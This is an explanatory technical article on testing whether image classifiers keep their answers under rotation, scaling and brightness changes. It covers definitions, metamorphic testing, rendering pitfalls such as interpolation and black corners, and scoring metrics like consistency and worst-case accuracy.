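# Invariance testing of machine-learned models: rotation, scale, brightness and similar transformations

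## What it means for a model to be invariant

Invariance testing checks whether a machine-learned model's output stays the same when its input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, a picture classifier learns from many labelled photographs to name the main object in a new one. Rotating a photograph of a cat by ten degrees, enlarging it or brightening it may change almost every pixel value, but the picture still shows a cat, so the classifier should still label it "cat". If it does so each time, it is invariant to those changes.

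Invariance matters because cameras tilt and light varies once a model is in use, and a high score on upright, well-lit test pictures is weak evidence that the model will do well on tilted or dark ones. Rotation, size and brightness are convenient to test because a tester can set each with a single number. In the doctoral thesis *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, Liao (2024) contrasts them with backgrounds, which a tester cannot put in order without first deciding what makes two scenes similar.

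### What counts as the answer

A classifier's last step, usually a function called softmax, gives each class a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose the upright cat gets 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.03 for "fox", while the tilted cat gets 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The label is still "cat", but the scores have changed, and rotating the image a few more degrees might change the label too.

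So a model can be invariant in a weaker or a stronger sense. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) uses the stronger one. It measures the divergence (a kind of distance between two sets of probabilities) between the model's scores for the original picture and its scores for the transformed one, and the model is completely invariant if the divergence is zero.

A model's internal features can also be invariant. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) splits a network into a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into scores. If rotating the picture doesn't change the numbers, it doesn't change the scores either. But the scores can stay the same even when the numbers change, because the classifier may discard the difference. Below, "answer" means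 the label unless stated otherwise.

### The definition, and why testers can only estimate it

Write M for the model, x for an input and M(x) for the answer. Write t for one particular change, say a turn of ten degrees, and T for a transformation family, meaning a set of versions of one change, ordered by a parameter such as the angle, and including no change at all. Turns from -15° to 15° in steps of 1° make a family of 31. The model is invariant to the family if, for every input x and every t in T,

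M(x) = M(t(x)).

Liao requires a model to give the same answer under any two transformations in the family. Since the family includes leaving the picture unchanged, this is equivalent to requiring that every transformed picture get the same answer as the original. Both versions are strict, because a model fails if its answer for one photograph changes from "cat" to "dog" at a single angle.

Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, start from the inputs instead of the transformations. They imagine the set of all possible inputs and, within it, subsets whose members are "largely similar" but vary in one particular aspect. A model is invariant to that aspect if any two members of the same subset get the same answer. For the cat, the subset would hold pictures of that cat on that sofa at every tilt, including those that a photographer would get by really tilting the camera. This seems closer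 to what people have in mind when they call a model rotation-invariant. Unfortunately nobody can measure it, for which Liao and colleagues give three reasons:

- No tester can identify all the subsets or collect every member of even one.
- "Largely similar" is imprecise, and people will disagree about where a subset ends.
- There is no ground truth for the function that should turn all the disagreements into a level of variance.

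More data would ease the first problem but not the other two. The third is easy to underrate. Suppose one model makes occasional mistakes at every angle, and another makes none up to 10° but fails badly beyond that. Which model is more invariant depends on how far the pictures will tilt in use, which no formula can determine.

Testers therefore use a computer to apply every member of a transformation family to each picture in a finite test set, then compare the model's outputs. The result is an estimate of invariance for those pictures and transformations. A later section covers ways to condense it into a score.

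### When the output should move

Sometimes the right answer changes along with the input. An object detector returns a label and also a bounding box, a rectangle around the object it has found. Turn the picture, and the label should stay "cat" while the box should turn with the cat. The name for this second property is equivariance. Kvinge and colleagues write it, for a model f and a transformation g, as

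f(gx) = g f(x).

The left side is the model's output on the transformed picture. The right side is the model's output on the original picture, transformed afterwards. The model is equivariant if the two are equal. Suppose a detector draws a box around a cat in a picture 100 pixels square, and the box is centred 20 pixels across and 30 down from the top left corner. After the picture is rotated a quarter turn clockwise, the cat's centre is 70 pixels across and 20 down, so an equivariant detector must centre its box there.

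Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output. Then g f(x) = f(x), and the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), which is the earlier definition in different notation. A good detector needs invariant labels and equivariant boxes.

The change g makes to the output need not look like the change it makes to the input, so anyone who tests for equivariance with the simple formula has to get the expected output change right first. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) ran an edge-finding filter, the Sobel-X filter, on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of four pixels by four. When an image is rotated by 180°, the filter's output rotates too, but every value also changes sign. A tester who expected only the rotation would record a large error, although the output is perfectly predictable. Their own measure, which scores from 0 to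 1 how completely the two outputs determine each other, was 1.0000 for the half turn and 0.1954 for a quarter turn, for which the filter lacks the symmetry.

### Changes that nobody can undo exactly

The mathematics behind these definitions speaks of groups. A group of transformations contains the option of doing nothing, allows any two members to follow one another, and holds an exact undo for every member. (There is also a technical condition, associativity, about bracketing.)

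Rotations by multiples of 90° satisfy this on a square grid of pixels. A quarter turn moves each pixel's value, unchanged, to a position on the same grid, so three more quarter turns restore the original image.

Unlike a quarter turn, a turn of 7° puts the new pixel positions between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate, that is, estimate each value from its neighbours. This blurs the picture slightly, and the corners swing out of the frame. Turning back by 7° blurs it again. Schlesinger and colleagues measured the effect of rotation without a model by comparing the raw pixels of 128 handwritten digits with those of their turned copies. On a grid of 29 by 29 pixels, their dissimilarity score was exactly zero at the four quarter turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at the intermediate angles they tried. On finer grids, the difference vanished.

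The authors warn that lost detail barely affects this score, so those small numbers may understate the loss. On a more direct measure, a network designed to be rotation-equivariant showed no error at 90° and a relative error of 0.134 at about 115°, which they attribute to interpolation. Some of the inconsistency measured in a model may therefore come from the software the tester uses to transform the images.

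To shrink an image eightfold in each dimension, a program keeps one pixel in 64, preferably after blurring, and the fine detail is lost. Enlarging the result can only replace that detail with made-up detail. *Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) therefore treats shrinking as a semigroup, a set of operations that can be chained but not necessarily reversed.

A brightness change can't always be undone, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. If 60 is added to a pixel value of 230, the file format caps the result at 255, and subtracting 60 again gives 195. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect for saturation, the strength of a colour. Under an earlier method that clips values in this way, shifting saturation down by 0.75 and back up left an average error of 8.65 on the 0-to-255 scale.

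A tester can still check whether M(x) = M(t(x)), because the check does not require reversing t. But a failed check does not always mean the model is at fault. A cat shrunk to a single pixel is no longer recognisable, so it is not an error if the classifier stops labelling it "cat".

### Consistent, correct, and neither

An invariant model need not be correct. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly invariant to rotation, brightness and any other change, including changes that alter the correct label. It therefore helps to distinguish consistency from correctness. Consistency is the share of transformed inputs on which the model gives the same answer as on the original, right or wrong. Correctness is agreement with the true label. If a model labels a picture of a cat "dog" both upright and tilted, it is consistent but wrong. If it answers "dog" for the upright picture and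 "cat" when the picture is tilted by 5°, its consistency falls even though the second answer is correct.

Kvinge and colleagues found a real case that resembles the always-"cat" program. They compared convolutional networks (a standard design for images) trained to recognize digits with untrained networks that had random weights. When images were rotated in steps of 45°, the untrained networks' output scores were far more invariant than those of the trained networks. They were also more invariant than those of trained networks with rotation equivariance built into their design. The researchers suspect that an untrained network gives much the same output for any image.

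Some researchers guard against this by counting a match only when the shared answer is also correct, which is the idea behind worst-case accuracy. This is sensible where labels exist, but the result then combines invariance with accuracy. A low value could come from a model whose answers change under the transformation or from one that was already wrong on the original inputs.

### Invariance that nobody wants

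A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit reader that is invariant to half turns gives both the same label and cannot tell them apart. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses digits under a half turn to distinguish three cases. Invariance is correct for a 0, which keeps its label when turned, and incorrect for a 6, whose label changes. It is extrinsic for a 4, because upside-down 4s do not occur in the data, so no label contradicts the symmetry.

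They also calculate how much error incorrect invariance causes. An invariant model must give the same answer for an input and all its transformed versions, so at best it picks the label that covers the most data among them and gets the rest wrong. In their example, two inputs that transform into each other have different labels and make up 40% and 30% of the data. Any invariant classifier then gets at least 30% of the data wrong, however large or well trained it is. Similarly, if 6s and 9s each made up a tenth of all digits and every one turned exactly into the other, a classifier invariant to half turns would misread at least a tenth of all digits.

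The range of a transformation matters as much as its kind, because a 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but one rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. The invariance a model needs also depends on its task. Liao observes that a surveillance system needs strong size invariance, since people appear larger or smaller depending on where they stand, whereas a model that grades vegetables by size must not have it. A test result that counts as a pass for the surveillance system would therefore be a fatal defect in the vegetable grader. Liao leaves the decision to each model's developer, which seems right for now because someone has to state which changes should not matter before any test can begin.

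### Testing without the right answers

The method has a precursor in ordinary software testing. A conventional test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. Testers call the source of that expected output an oracle, and often there isn't one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original problem. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can therefore swap the two ends and run the program again. If the lengths differ, the program has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the true distance.

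A rule like this, which links the outputs for two related inputs, is a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) gives an even shorter example: the sine of π - x must equal the sine of x, whatever that value is.

The lack of an oracle is a serious problem in testing learned models, and the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) name it as the main challenge in their guidelines on testing AI-based systems. For the classifier, a usable relation is that rotating a photograph by up to ten degrees does not change the label, which is again the equation M(x) = M(t(x)). The tester can then use any photographs without having them labelled. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a single relation can serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests.

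Relations can also require the output to change. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, uses both types. Adding rain to a street scene should leave the detections unchanged, while repainting a red light green should change the detected colour to green.

Metamorphic testing removes the need for labels, but the tester must still judge which transformations preserve the answer. If that judgement is wrong, as it would be for a half turn that makes a 6 look like a 9, a violation is not evidence of a fault in the model. If the judgement is right, a violation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. Agreement proves less, because both answers may be wrong. Chen and colleagues proposed the technique as an addition to other ways of choosing tests. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs each "must-hold"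 edit with a "must-change" one, because a model that ignores real changes could pass the "must-hold" tests alone.

Liao and colleagues regard metamorphic and invariance testing as closely related but different in purpose. In the shortest-path program, a single violation is a bug to fix. A picture classifier will almost certainly violate its relation for some pictures, so the tester needs to know how often this happens, for which pictures, and at what angle of rotation it starts.

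## Choosing the transformation, its range and how it is rendered

To find the angle at which a classifier starts to fail, a tester needs a set of rotated pictures. Making them involves choosing which attribute to vary, how far and in what steps to vary it, and how the software should draw the changed picture. The drawing method is easy to overlook, but a careless choice can cause failures unrelated to rotation.

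### Which attribute to vary

A sensible way to start choosing transformations is to consider where the model will be used. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues point out in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) that surveillance cameras may view a scene from overhead or from one side, and must work in low light, rain, fog and glare.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, chose transformations more systematically. They began with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could imitate. Of 50 transformations in two software collections, 45 matched an entry on the list. They kept the 31 that could vary continuously, then took one for each hazard, which left eight, including brightness, contrast and defocus blur.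 A tester can apply the same reasoning without the checklist by naming the physical event that each operation imitates and dropping any operation that doesn't imitate one.

Colour, like size, matters for some labels but not others. Liao gives the example of blood, where changing the dark red may change what the picture means.

### How far the change may go

De Silva and colleagues say that a useful test transformation must be strong enough to expose faults and must leave the picture in the same category.

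The conditions at the site where the model is used set one limit on the range of a transformation. A camera bolted to a wall may sag by a few degrees, while people hold phones at any angle. A tester can find the actual range by measuring a sample of past pictures. The other limit is what people can still recognise. If conditions at the site go beyond that limit, for example because a yard is almost black at night, the yard needs a lamp whatever the test results are.

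Limiting the brightness setting itself works badly, because adding 60 to every pixel may make a dark picture easier to read but wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore set their limits on an image-quality measure, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which compares an altered picture with its original and estimates how much of the visual information remains. They define visual change as 1 - VIF, so 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss.

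To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 people pictures online, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked whether each contained a car. Each of the eight transformations had 1,000 altered pictures, and five people judged each one. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on unaltered or barely altered pictures. They did this separately for accuracy and for the consistency of people's answers. They tested four of the transformations twice, once with ImageNet photographs and once with 32-by-32-pixel pictures from CIFAR-10. The table shows how much visual change people tolerated before their performance dropped.

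| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The paper's main text gives slightly lower ImageNet limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86. People tolerate large changes, but the accuracy limits are all lower for the tiny images, so a tester shouldn't apply one dataset's limits to another. The consistency limit for contrast jumps from 0.28 to 0.86, which looks more like noise in the estimate than a real feature of human vision.

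In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment of the same kind, with 7,718 people, 14 transformations and 16 categories to choose from. Accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and steeply beyond it. For one kind of noise, the turning point was at a visual change of about 0.8.

The same study shows that testing only a few strengths can leave parts of the scale of visual change untested. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered pictures, has five fixed strengths for each change, and its brightened pictures cover only 59% of the scale. Almost none of its pictures with Gaussian noise fall in the milder half. When Shen and colleagues tested across the whole scale, two versions of one network swapped places in the ranking.

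In both experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and answered an easy question. They would probably cope with stronger changes if they had longer to look. But telling two makes of car apart is much harder than spotting a car, so the safe range for the harder task may be much narrower.

VIF does not work for rotation or resizing, which move the picture's content instead of degrading it in place. For these transformations the tester has to ask people directly, and published experiments help only a little. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), 89 people took part in ten experiments, where they briefly saw computer-drawn objects and sorted them into two or four categories. The objects varied in position, size, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth, which brings another side into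 view. Size and rotation in depth affected people most.

No single maximum angle suits every object. *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models* (2022) reports that people and retrained networks can still make coarse judgements, such as whether a picture contains an animal, when the picture is rotated. But in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people had trouble recognising a jellyfish and a parachute that were rotated from their usual view only in the picture plane. The same paper explains that a limit for each object is hard to measure because someone who has recognised an object at one angle recognises it more easily at the next.

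Testers can check a rotation range by showing the most extreme version of each picture to a few people who have not seen it at any other angle, and narrowing the range until those people reliably give the right label. De Silva and colleagues automated a related check by having LLaVA, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, score altered pictures for realism on nine criteria, including consistent lighting. This is cheaper than hiring people, but LLaVA may share weaknesses with the model under test, so it seems safer as a first filter than as the final check.

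### How fine the steps should be

Liao and colleagues recommend a range that is symmetric about zero, with evenly spaced values and the unchanged picture in the middle. Their examples are rotation from -90° to 90° in steps of 3°, which makes 61 versions of each picture, and brightness from -25% to 25% in steps of 1%, which makes 51. With 1,000 pictures, the rotation test takes 61,000 runs of the model. Varying both at once would take 3,111 versions of each picture, a problem discussed in a later section.

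A model that passes at two angles can still fail at an angle between them. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many angles a complete test would need. If the software rounds every pixel's new position to the nearest whole number, many neighbouring angles give exactly the same picture, so only a finite number need testing. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels and turns of up to 2° either way, that number is at most 95,496, whereas a test in steps of 1° tries five. Brightness needs far fewer tests. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so only 511 different amounts, from -255 to 255, can be added, and a tester can run them all.

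Few testers will want to try 95,496 angles. With less computation, they can halve the step between angles for a hundred of the pictures and see whether the new angles reveal failures that the old ones missed.

### How the software draws the new picture

To rotate a picture about its centre, measure each pixel's position (x, y) from the centre. A turn by an angle θ moves it to (x', y'), where

x' = x cos θ - y sin θ

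y' = x sin θ + y cos θ.

The four coefficients make up the rotation matrix. If y increases downwards, as it does in most image files, a positive θ turns the picture clockwise. Resizing by a factor s gives x' = sx and y' = sy.

Rotating a picture 15° clockwise moves a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre to a point 96.6 across and 25.9 down, where the grid has no pixel. Most software therefore takes each pixel of the new picture, calculates the position in the old picture that it came from, and interpolates a value there. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel, while bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four around the position. If the position lies on a row, a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 100 to one of value 200, the nearest-neighbour result is 100 and the bilinear result is 125. Nearest-neighbour interpolation leaves edges jagged,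 bilinear softens them, and bicubic, which uses sixteen old pixels, keeps them somewhat sharper than bilinear does.

The choice of interpolation method can change a test result drastically. In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) rotated CIFAR-10 pictures through the full circle in 1° steps and rendered them with all three methods. They had trained one network on the most difficult rotations of each picture, rendered with bilinear interpolation. This network labelled 50% of the pictures correctly at every angle when the test also used bilinear interpolation, but only 37% with nearest-neighbour. For another network, with an added step that first straightened each picture, the figures were 69% and 35%.

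Rotating an image in software requires interpolating between its pixels, which doesn't happen when a camera is tilted. So if a model fails under one interpolation method but not another, the interpolation is a likelier cause than the rotation itself. Testers should at least report which method they used.

### Black corners

Turning a square picture inside its own frame pushes its four corners out and leaves four empty triangles, which many programs fill with black. The four triangles pushed out and the four left empty all have the same shape and size. Call the longest side of each triangle h, and let the frame have sides of length 1. Each side of the frame is then made up of h, h sin θ and h cos θ, so h = 1 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ). The area of one triangle is ½ h² sin θ cos θ, and the four empty ones together take up

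sin 2θ / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)²

of the frame. That is 4% at 5°, 10% at 15°, 15% at 30° and 17% at 45°. A classifier that changes its answer at 15° may have failed on the tilted cat, or it may have failed on black triangles covering a tenth of the picture.

Several remedies exist, and each changes something else.

Padding adds a border before the rotation, so that no part of the original picture leaves the frame, but it also adds more black to the image. *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) pads with zeros, which are black, and *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes the same set-up as a "black canvas". A canvas large enough for every angle has sides 1.41 times as long as the picture's, and if the software then shrinks the canvas to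 the model's input size, everything in the picture becomes 29% smaller in width and height. The unrotated picture needs the same canvas, or the two pictures will differ in size as well as angle.

Reflection fills the empty corners with a mirror image of the nearby picture. This avoids black corners, but may duplicate part of an object near the edge, such as an ear or a wheel. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) screened for this by turning each picture by 45° and measuring how much the filled corners differed from the original ones. A large difference suggests that the turn has cut through the object and mirrored part of it. The researchers then set a threshold by hand and inspected the remaining classes by eye. The choice between black and mirrored filling also affects accuracy. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017)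 found that accuracy dropped significantly when a model was trained with one and tested with the other.

A circular mask blacks out everything outside a circle around the centre of the image, as in *TSS* (2020). The black area is then the same at every angle, provided the tester also masks the unrotated image. The mask removes 21% of a square image, including anything of interest in the corners.

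Cropping keeps only the largest upright rectangle that fits inside the rotated picture. For a square picture, this leaves 67% of the area at 15° and 50% at 45°. Enlarging the crop to the model's input size also makes everything in it 22% bigger at 15°, so the test changes size as well as rotation. Using the same crop at every angle, including zero, avoids this problem if the crop is small enough for the largest angle.

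Turns by multiples of 90° avoid the problem, but they reveal nothing about a camera that has sagged by 7°.

For small angles, the fixed crop seems the best of these, especially when the original photograph is larger than the model's input. Real scenery then fills the corners, as it would if the camera had tilted, and the image loses little detail.

### Telling the causes apart

Cropping the borders off a rotated image can still leave evidence of the rotation. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated, and cropped out the borders because they would have revealed the angle. But the photographs were JPEGs, which are compressed in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and this leaves a faint grid that rotates with the picture. When Woehrer saved the rotated test pictures as JPEGs again, which largely overwrites the old grid with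 an upright one, one network's average error rose from 2.84° to 24.45°.

Two control tests confirmed the cause. In the first, Woehrer rotated pictures of pure noise, which have no upright direction. The grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the network could find the angle only up to a multiple of 90°. Guessing would come within 5° of it 11.1% of the time. The network was within 5° on 12.9% of pictures when the noise had no grid, and on 96.1% when strong compression had given it one. In the second test, Woehrer stamped a grid on photographs at 20° to their content. The two networks tested this way followed the grid on 97% of the pictures.

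An ordinary classifier is less likely to depend on the grid than those networks, which were trained to find the angle. But networks can evidently use differences that people would never notice. A simple precaution is to save every version, including the unrotated one, as a JPEG of the same quality after the transformation.

The same approach works for a classifier that fails at 15°. The tester changes one suspect at a time and leaves the cat upright:

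- Paint the black triangles for 15° onto the upright picture. If the label changes, the corners are enough to explain the failure.
- Blur the upright picture about as much as interpolation would. If the label changes, lost sharpness is enough.
- Turn the picture by 15° and back again. The cat is upright, but the picture has been through the software and lost its corners.

Suppose the model's label changes for 80 of 1,000 photographs when they are rotated by 15°. If, without rotation, painting the corners also changes the label for 50 of those 80, and blurring changes it for another 10, then the tilt is the most likely cause for only the remaining 20.

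Rotating a picture and then rotating it back overstates the damage from interpolation, because it interpolates twice and the real test does so once. Double interpolation may have lowered accuracy in an experiment by Gandikota and colleagues. A network trained on rotated pictures scored 85.5% on ordinary test pictures, but 79.3% when they added a straightening step at test time only. They suspected the score fell because the network had never seen doubly interpolated pictures. A fairer comparison is to rotate one copy of a picture by 7.5° twice and another by 7.5° and back, then mask both with the same circle, so that both copies have been interpolated twice but only the first is tilted.

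### Shrinking and brightening

To test invariance to scale, the tester has to change how much of the frame the object fills. Many classifiers resize every picture to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so enlarging the whole picture changes almost nothing in the network's input.

Shrinking the picture inside its frame by a factor s leaves 1 - s² of the frame empty. That is 19% at s = 0.9, more than any rotation leaves, and 75% at s = 0.5. Black borders are therefore even more likely to be the cause of a failure here than in a rotation test. The best remedy is again to start from a larger original. The tester cuts out a wider window around the cat and reduces it to the input size, which makes the cat smaller and fills the border with real scenery.

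The detail lost in shrinking may also change the label, and if the software doesn't blur the picture before shrinking it, stripes and textures can turn into false patterns. To test for lost detail alone, the tester can shrink the picture and enlarge it to its original size. If the label changes even though the cat is as big as before, the missing detail caused the change. To test the border alone, the tester can lay it over the edges of the full-size picture without covering the cat.

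For brightness there are two common operations on a pixel value v:

v' = v + b, or v' = av,

with any result below 0 or above 255 clipped to that limit. Pei and colleagues call the first brightness and the second contrast, but other software uses "brightness" for multiplication, so a report that says only "brightness +25%" is ambiguous. Adding keeps the difference between two pixels the same, while multiplying stretches or shrinks it. With b = 60, values of 100 and 140 become 160 and 200, and with a = 1.6 they become 160 and 224.

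When b is 60, neighbouring pixels of 200 and 240 are both clipped to 255, and the edge between them disappears. White fur against a pale wall may vanish while a black cat in the same picture stays clear. A tester can count the share of clipped pixels in each version and check whether failures rise with it. As a control, the tester can also add 60, clip, and then subtract 60. This restores roughly the original brightness but not the detail in the highlights, so a changed label points to the lost detail rather than to brightness itself.

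### When a rotated photograph is a poor substitute

Rotating a photograph also rotates the horizon, the shadows and the floor. Except at the corners, this imitates a tilted camera well, but it is a poor imitation of a tipped-over chair, because in a real room the floor would stay level and the light would still come from above. Liao distinguishes image rotation from object rotation, which rotates the object but not the background, and from 3D rotation, which needs an estimate of depth to rotate a flat picture in space.

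According to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, networks trained on rotated images recognize objects well when they are rotated in the picture plane but still poorly when they are rotated in depth. A classifier could therefore pass an in-plane rotation test at every angle and still fail to recognize a chair seen from behind.

Changing brightness in software also differs from changing the lighting in a scene. Multiplying pixel values leaves shadows in place, whereas moving a lamp across the room shifts them. A photograph taken in the dark is grainier than a daylight photograph darkened by software.

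Collected pictures can fill some of these gaps. Liao lists several collections that photographers made under controlled conditions. In one, four cameras mounted close together photographed the same scenes simultaneously. Two others used a dome of fixed lamps, one with 25 repeatable lighting conditions and the other with 64. But such pictures cost far more to make than rotated copies, and the conditions rarely vary in fine steps. Outside a studio, several things also tend to change together. A second camera usually brings a different viewpoint, resolution and light, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the model's answer.

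Software-rotated copies and real photographs work best together. Software can easily produce a copy for every degree of rotation, and a small set of photographs can show whether those copies are reliable. For instance, a tester could photograph fifty objects with the camera level and then tilted by 5°, 10° and 15°, and compare the model's answers on the tilted photographs with its answers on rotated copies of the level ones. If the model fails on the copies but not on the photographs, the tester should fix the rendering before trying to fix the model.

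## Scoring a model's invariance

A test of 1,000 photographs at 31 angles produces 31,000 answers. To compare two models, or one model before and after a repair, the tester has to condense those answers into a few numbers. The common scores differ mainly in how much information they use, and all of them can make a bad model look good. The simplest needs only the model's predicted labels, while others also use the true labels, the model's confidence or its internal features.

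In the formulas below, m is the number of pictures and n the number of transformations.

### Consistency

Let s(i, j) be 1 if the model gives picture i the same label under transformation j as it gives the original, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

consistency = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j).

The sum should leave out the unchanged picture, which always matches itself. If it were included in a test of five angles, one of them zero, a model that changed its label at all four nonzero angles would still score 20%.

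Like a metamorphic test, consistency requires no true labels. But the first section's always-"cat" program scores 100%.

"Consistency" can also refer to a distance between outputs. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (Karella, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports a "rotation consistency index", the distance between the model's logits (its class scores before softmax) for the upright picture and for the rotated one. A lower index is better, but the index also depends on the size of the logits. If one network's logits are exactly twice another's, the two networks give every picture the same label, but the first has twice the index. The paper reports accuracy alongside the index.

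### Average accuracy

Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model labels picture i correctly under transformation j, and 0 if not. Then

average accuracy = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j).

The average accuracy over all tested transformations estimates how often the model will be right if each is equally likely. Liao objects that the average doesn't show where the errors are. It also depends on the range tested. Suppose a model labels 95% of pictures correctly at angles up to 10° in either direction and 50% at larger angles. In a test from -30° to 30° in steps of 2°, only 11 of the 31 angles are within 10°, so the average is 66%. In a test from -10° to 10°, it is 95%. If small tilts are common and large ones rare, the tester can weight each angle by how often it occurs.

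Many papers instead report the drop in accuracy, which is accuracy on the original pictures minus accuracy on the transformed ones. This is a poor measure of invariance because pictures the model gets wrong only after the transformation are offset by pictures it gets right only after the transformation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, an ImageNet network trained on rotated and shifted pictures labelled 66.0% of the original test pictures correctly, and 69.3% after a random rotation of up to 30°. The drop is negative, perhaps because the network had rarely seen a perfectly upright picture in training. But the network labelled only 47.3% of the pictures correctly at every one of the 31 angles in a grid over the same range, so for at least a fifth of the pictures, whether the label was correct depended on the angle.

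Signed differences cause the same problem when comparing features. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested ten networks that classify point clouds, the sets of points in space that laser scanners produce. They measured how similar each network's features were before and after an object was rotated, then subtracted the similarity at 120° from the similarity at 80°. For PointNet, the result for one axis was -0.210, meaning its features were closer to the original after the larger rotation. Averaging that with positive values for the other axes makes PointNet look less sensitive to rotation than it is.

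### Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy replaces the average over transformations with a product:

worst-case accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ c(i, j).

Each factor in a picture's product is one or zero, so a single error makes the product zero. The score is therefore the share of pictures that the model labels correctly under every transformation. Liao and colleagues' baseline is the same formula with s in place of c, which gives the share of pictures whose label never changes.

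Suppose two models each label ten pictures at five angles, and each makes one error per angle. The table shows which picture each model gets wrong at each angle.

| | -10° | -5° | 0° | 5° | 10° | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | no. 3 | no. 3 | no. 3 | no. 3 | no. 3 | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | no. 1 | no. 2 | no. 3 | no. 4 | no. 5 | 90% | 50% |

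Both models get 45 of 50 answers right, and both are 90% accurate at every angle, so a chart of accuracy against angle would not separate them. Model A's errors are all on picture 3, which it gets wrong at every angle, so rotation isn't the cause. If it gives that picture the same wrong label each time, its consistency is 100%. Model B makes one error on each of five pictures. Its consistency is 80%, because 8 of its 40 rotated answers differ from its upright answer for the same picture. Four of those are for picture 3, which it gets wrong only when upright, and the other four pictures it gets wrong account for one each.

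Worst-case accuracy is at most the accuracy at the worst single angle, and at least 100% minus the sum of the error rates at all the angles. Here those limits are 90% and 50%, so the two models are the extreme cases.

Errors on the upright pictures also lower the score. A model that labels 60% of the upright pictures correctly can't score above 60%, so a report has to give the upright accuracy next to the score.

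Some benchmarks use "worst case" for the worst single setting. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models that answer questions about pictures under 133 kinds and strengths of change. Their worst-case drop is the largest fall in accuracy under any one setting, which would be zero for both models in the table. They also report how many settings reduced a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. On one set of questions, no more than 13 settings had that effect on any of the nine main models, but the worst setting lowered each model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 percentage points, a drop that an average over all the settings would have largely hidden.

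### Worst-case accuracy depends on the grid

If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each tested point, independently of the others, a picture passes all n points with probability 0.99ⁿ. The same model therefore fails at least once on 27% of pictures when tested at 31 points, and on more than 99.9% when tested at 775.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* used grids of these two sizes. One had 31 angles from -30° to 30°, and the other combined each angle with five horizontal and five vertical shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture. The results below are for a standard network of the time on CIFAR-10.

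| Test | Pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 92.6% |
| One random rotation | 75.4% |
| All 31 rotations | 24.7% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.9% |
| The worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 20.1% |
| All 775 rotations and shifts | 2.8% |

The last three rows describe the same network and the same range of changes. The network scores 61%, 20% or 3%, depending on how many points in that range the tester tries.

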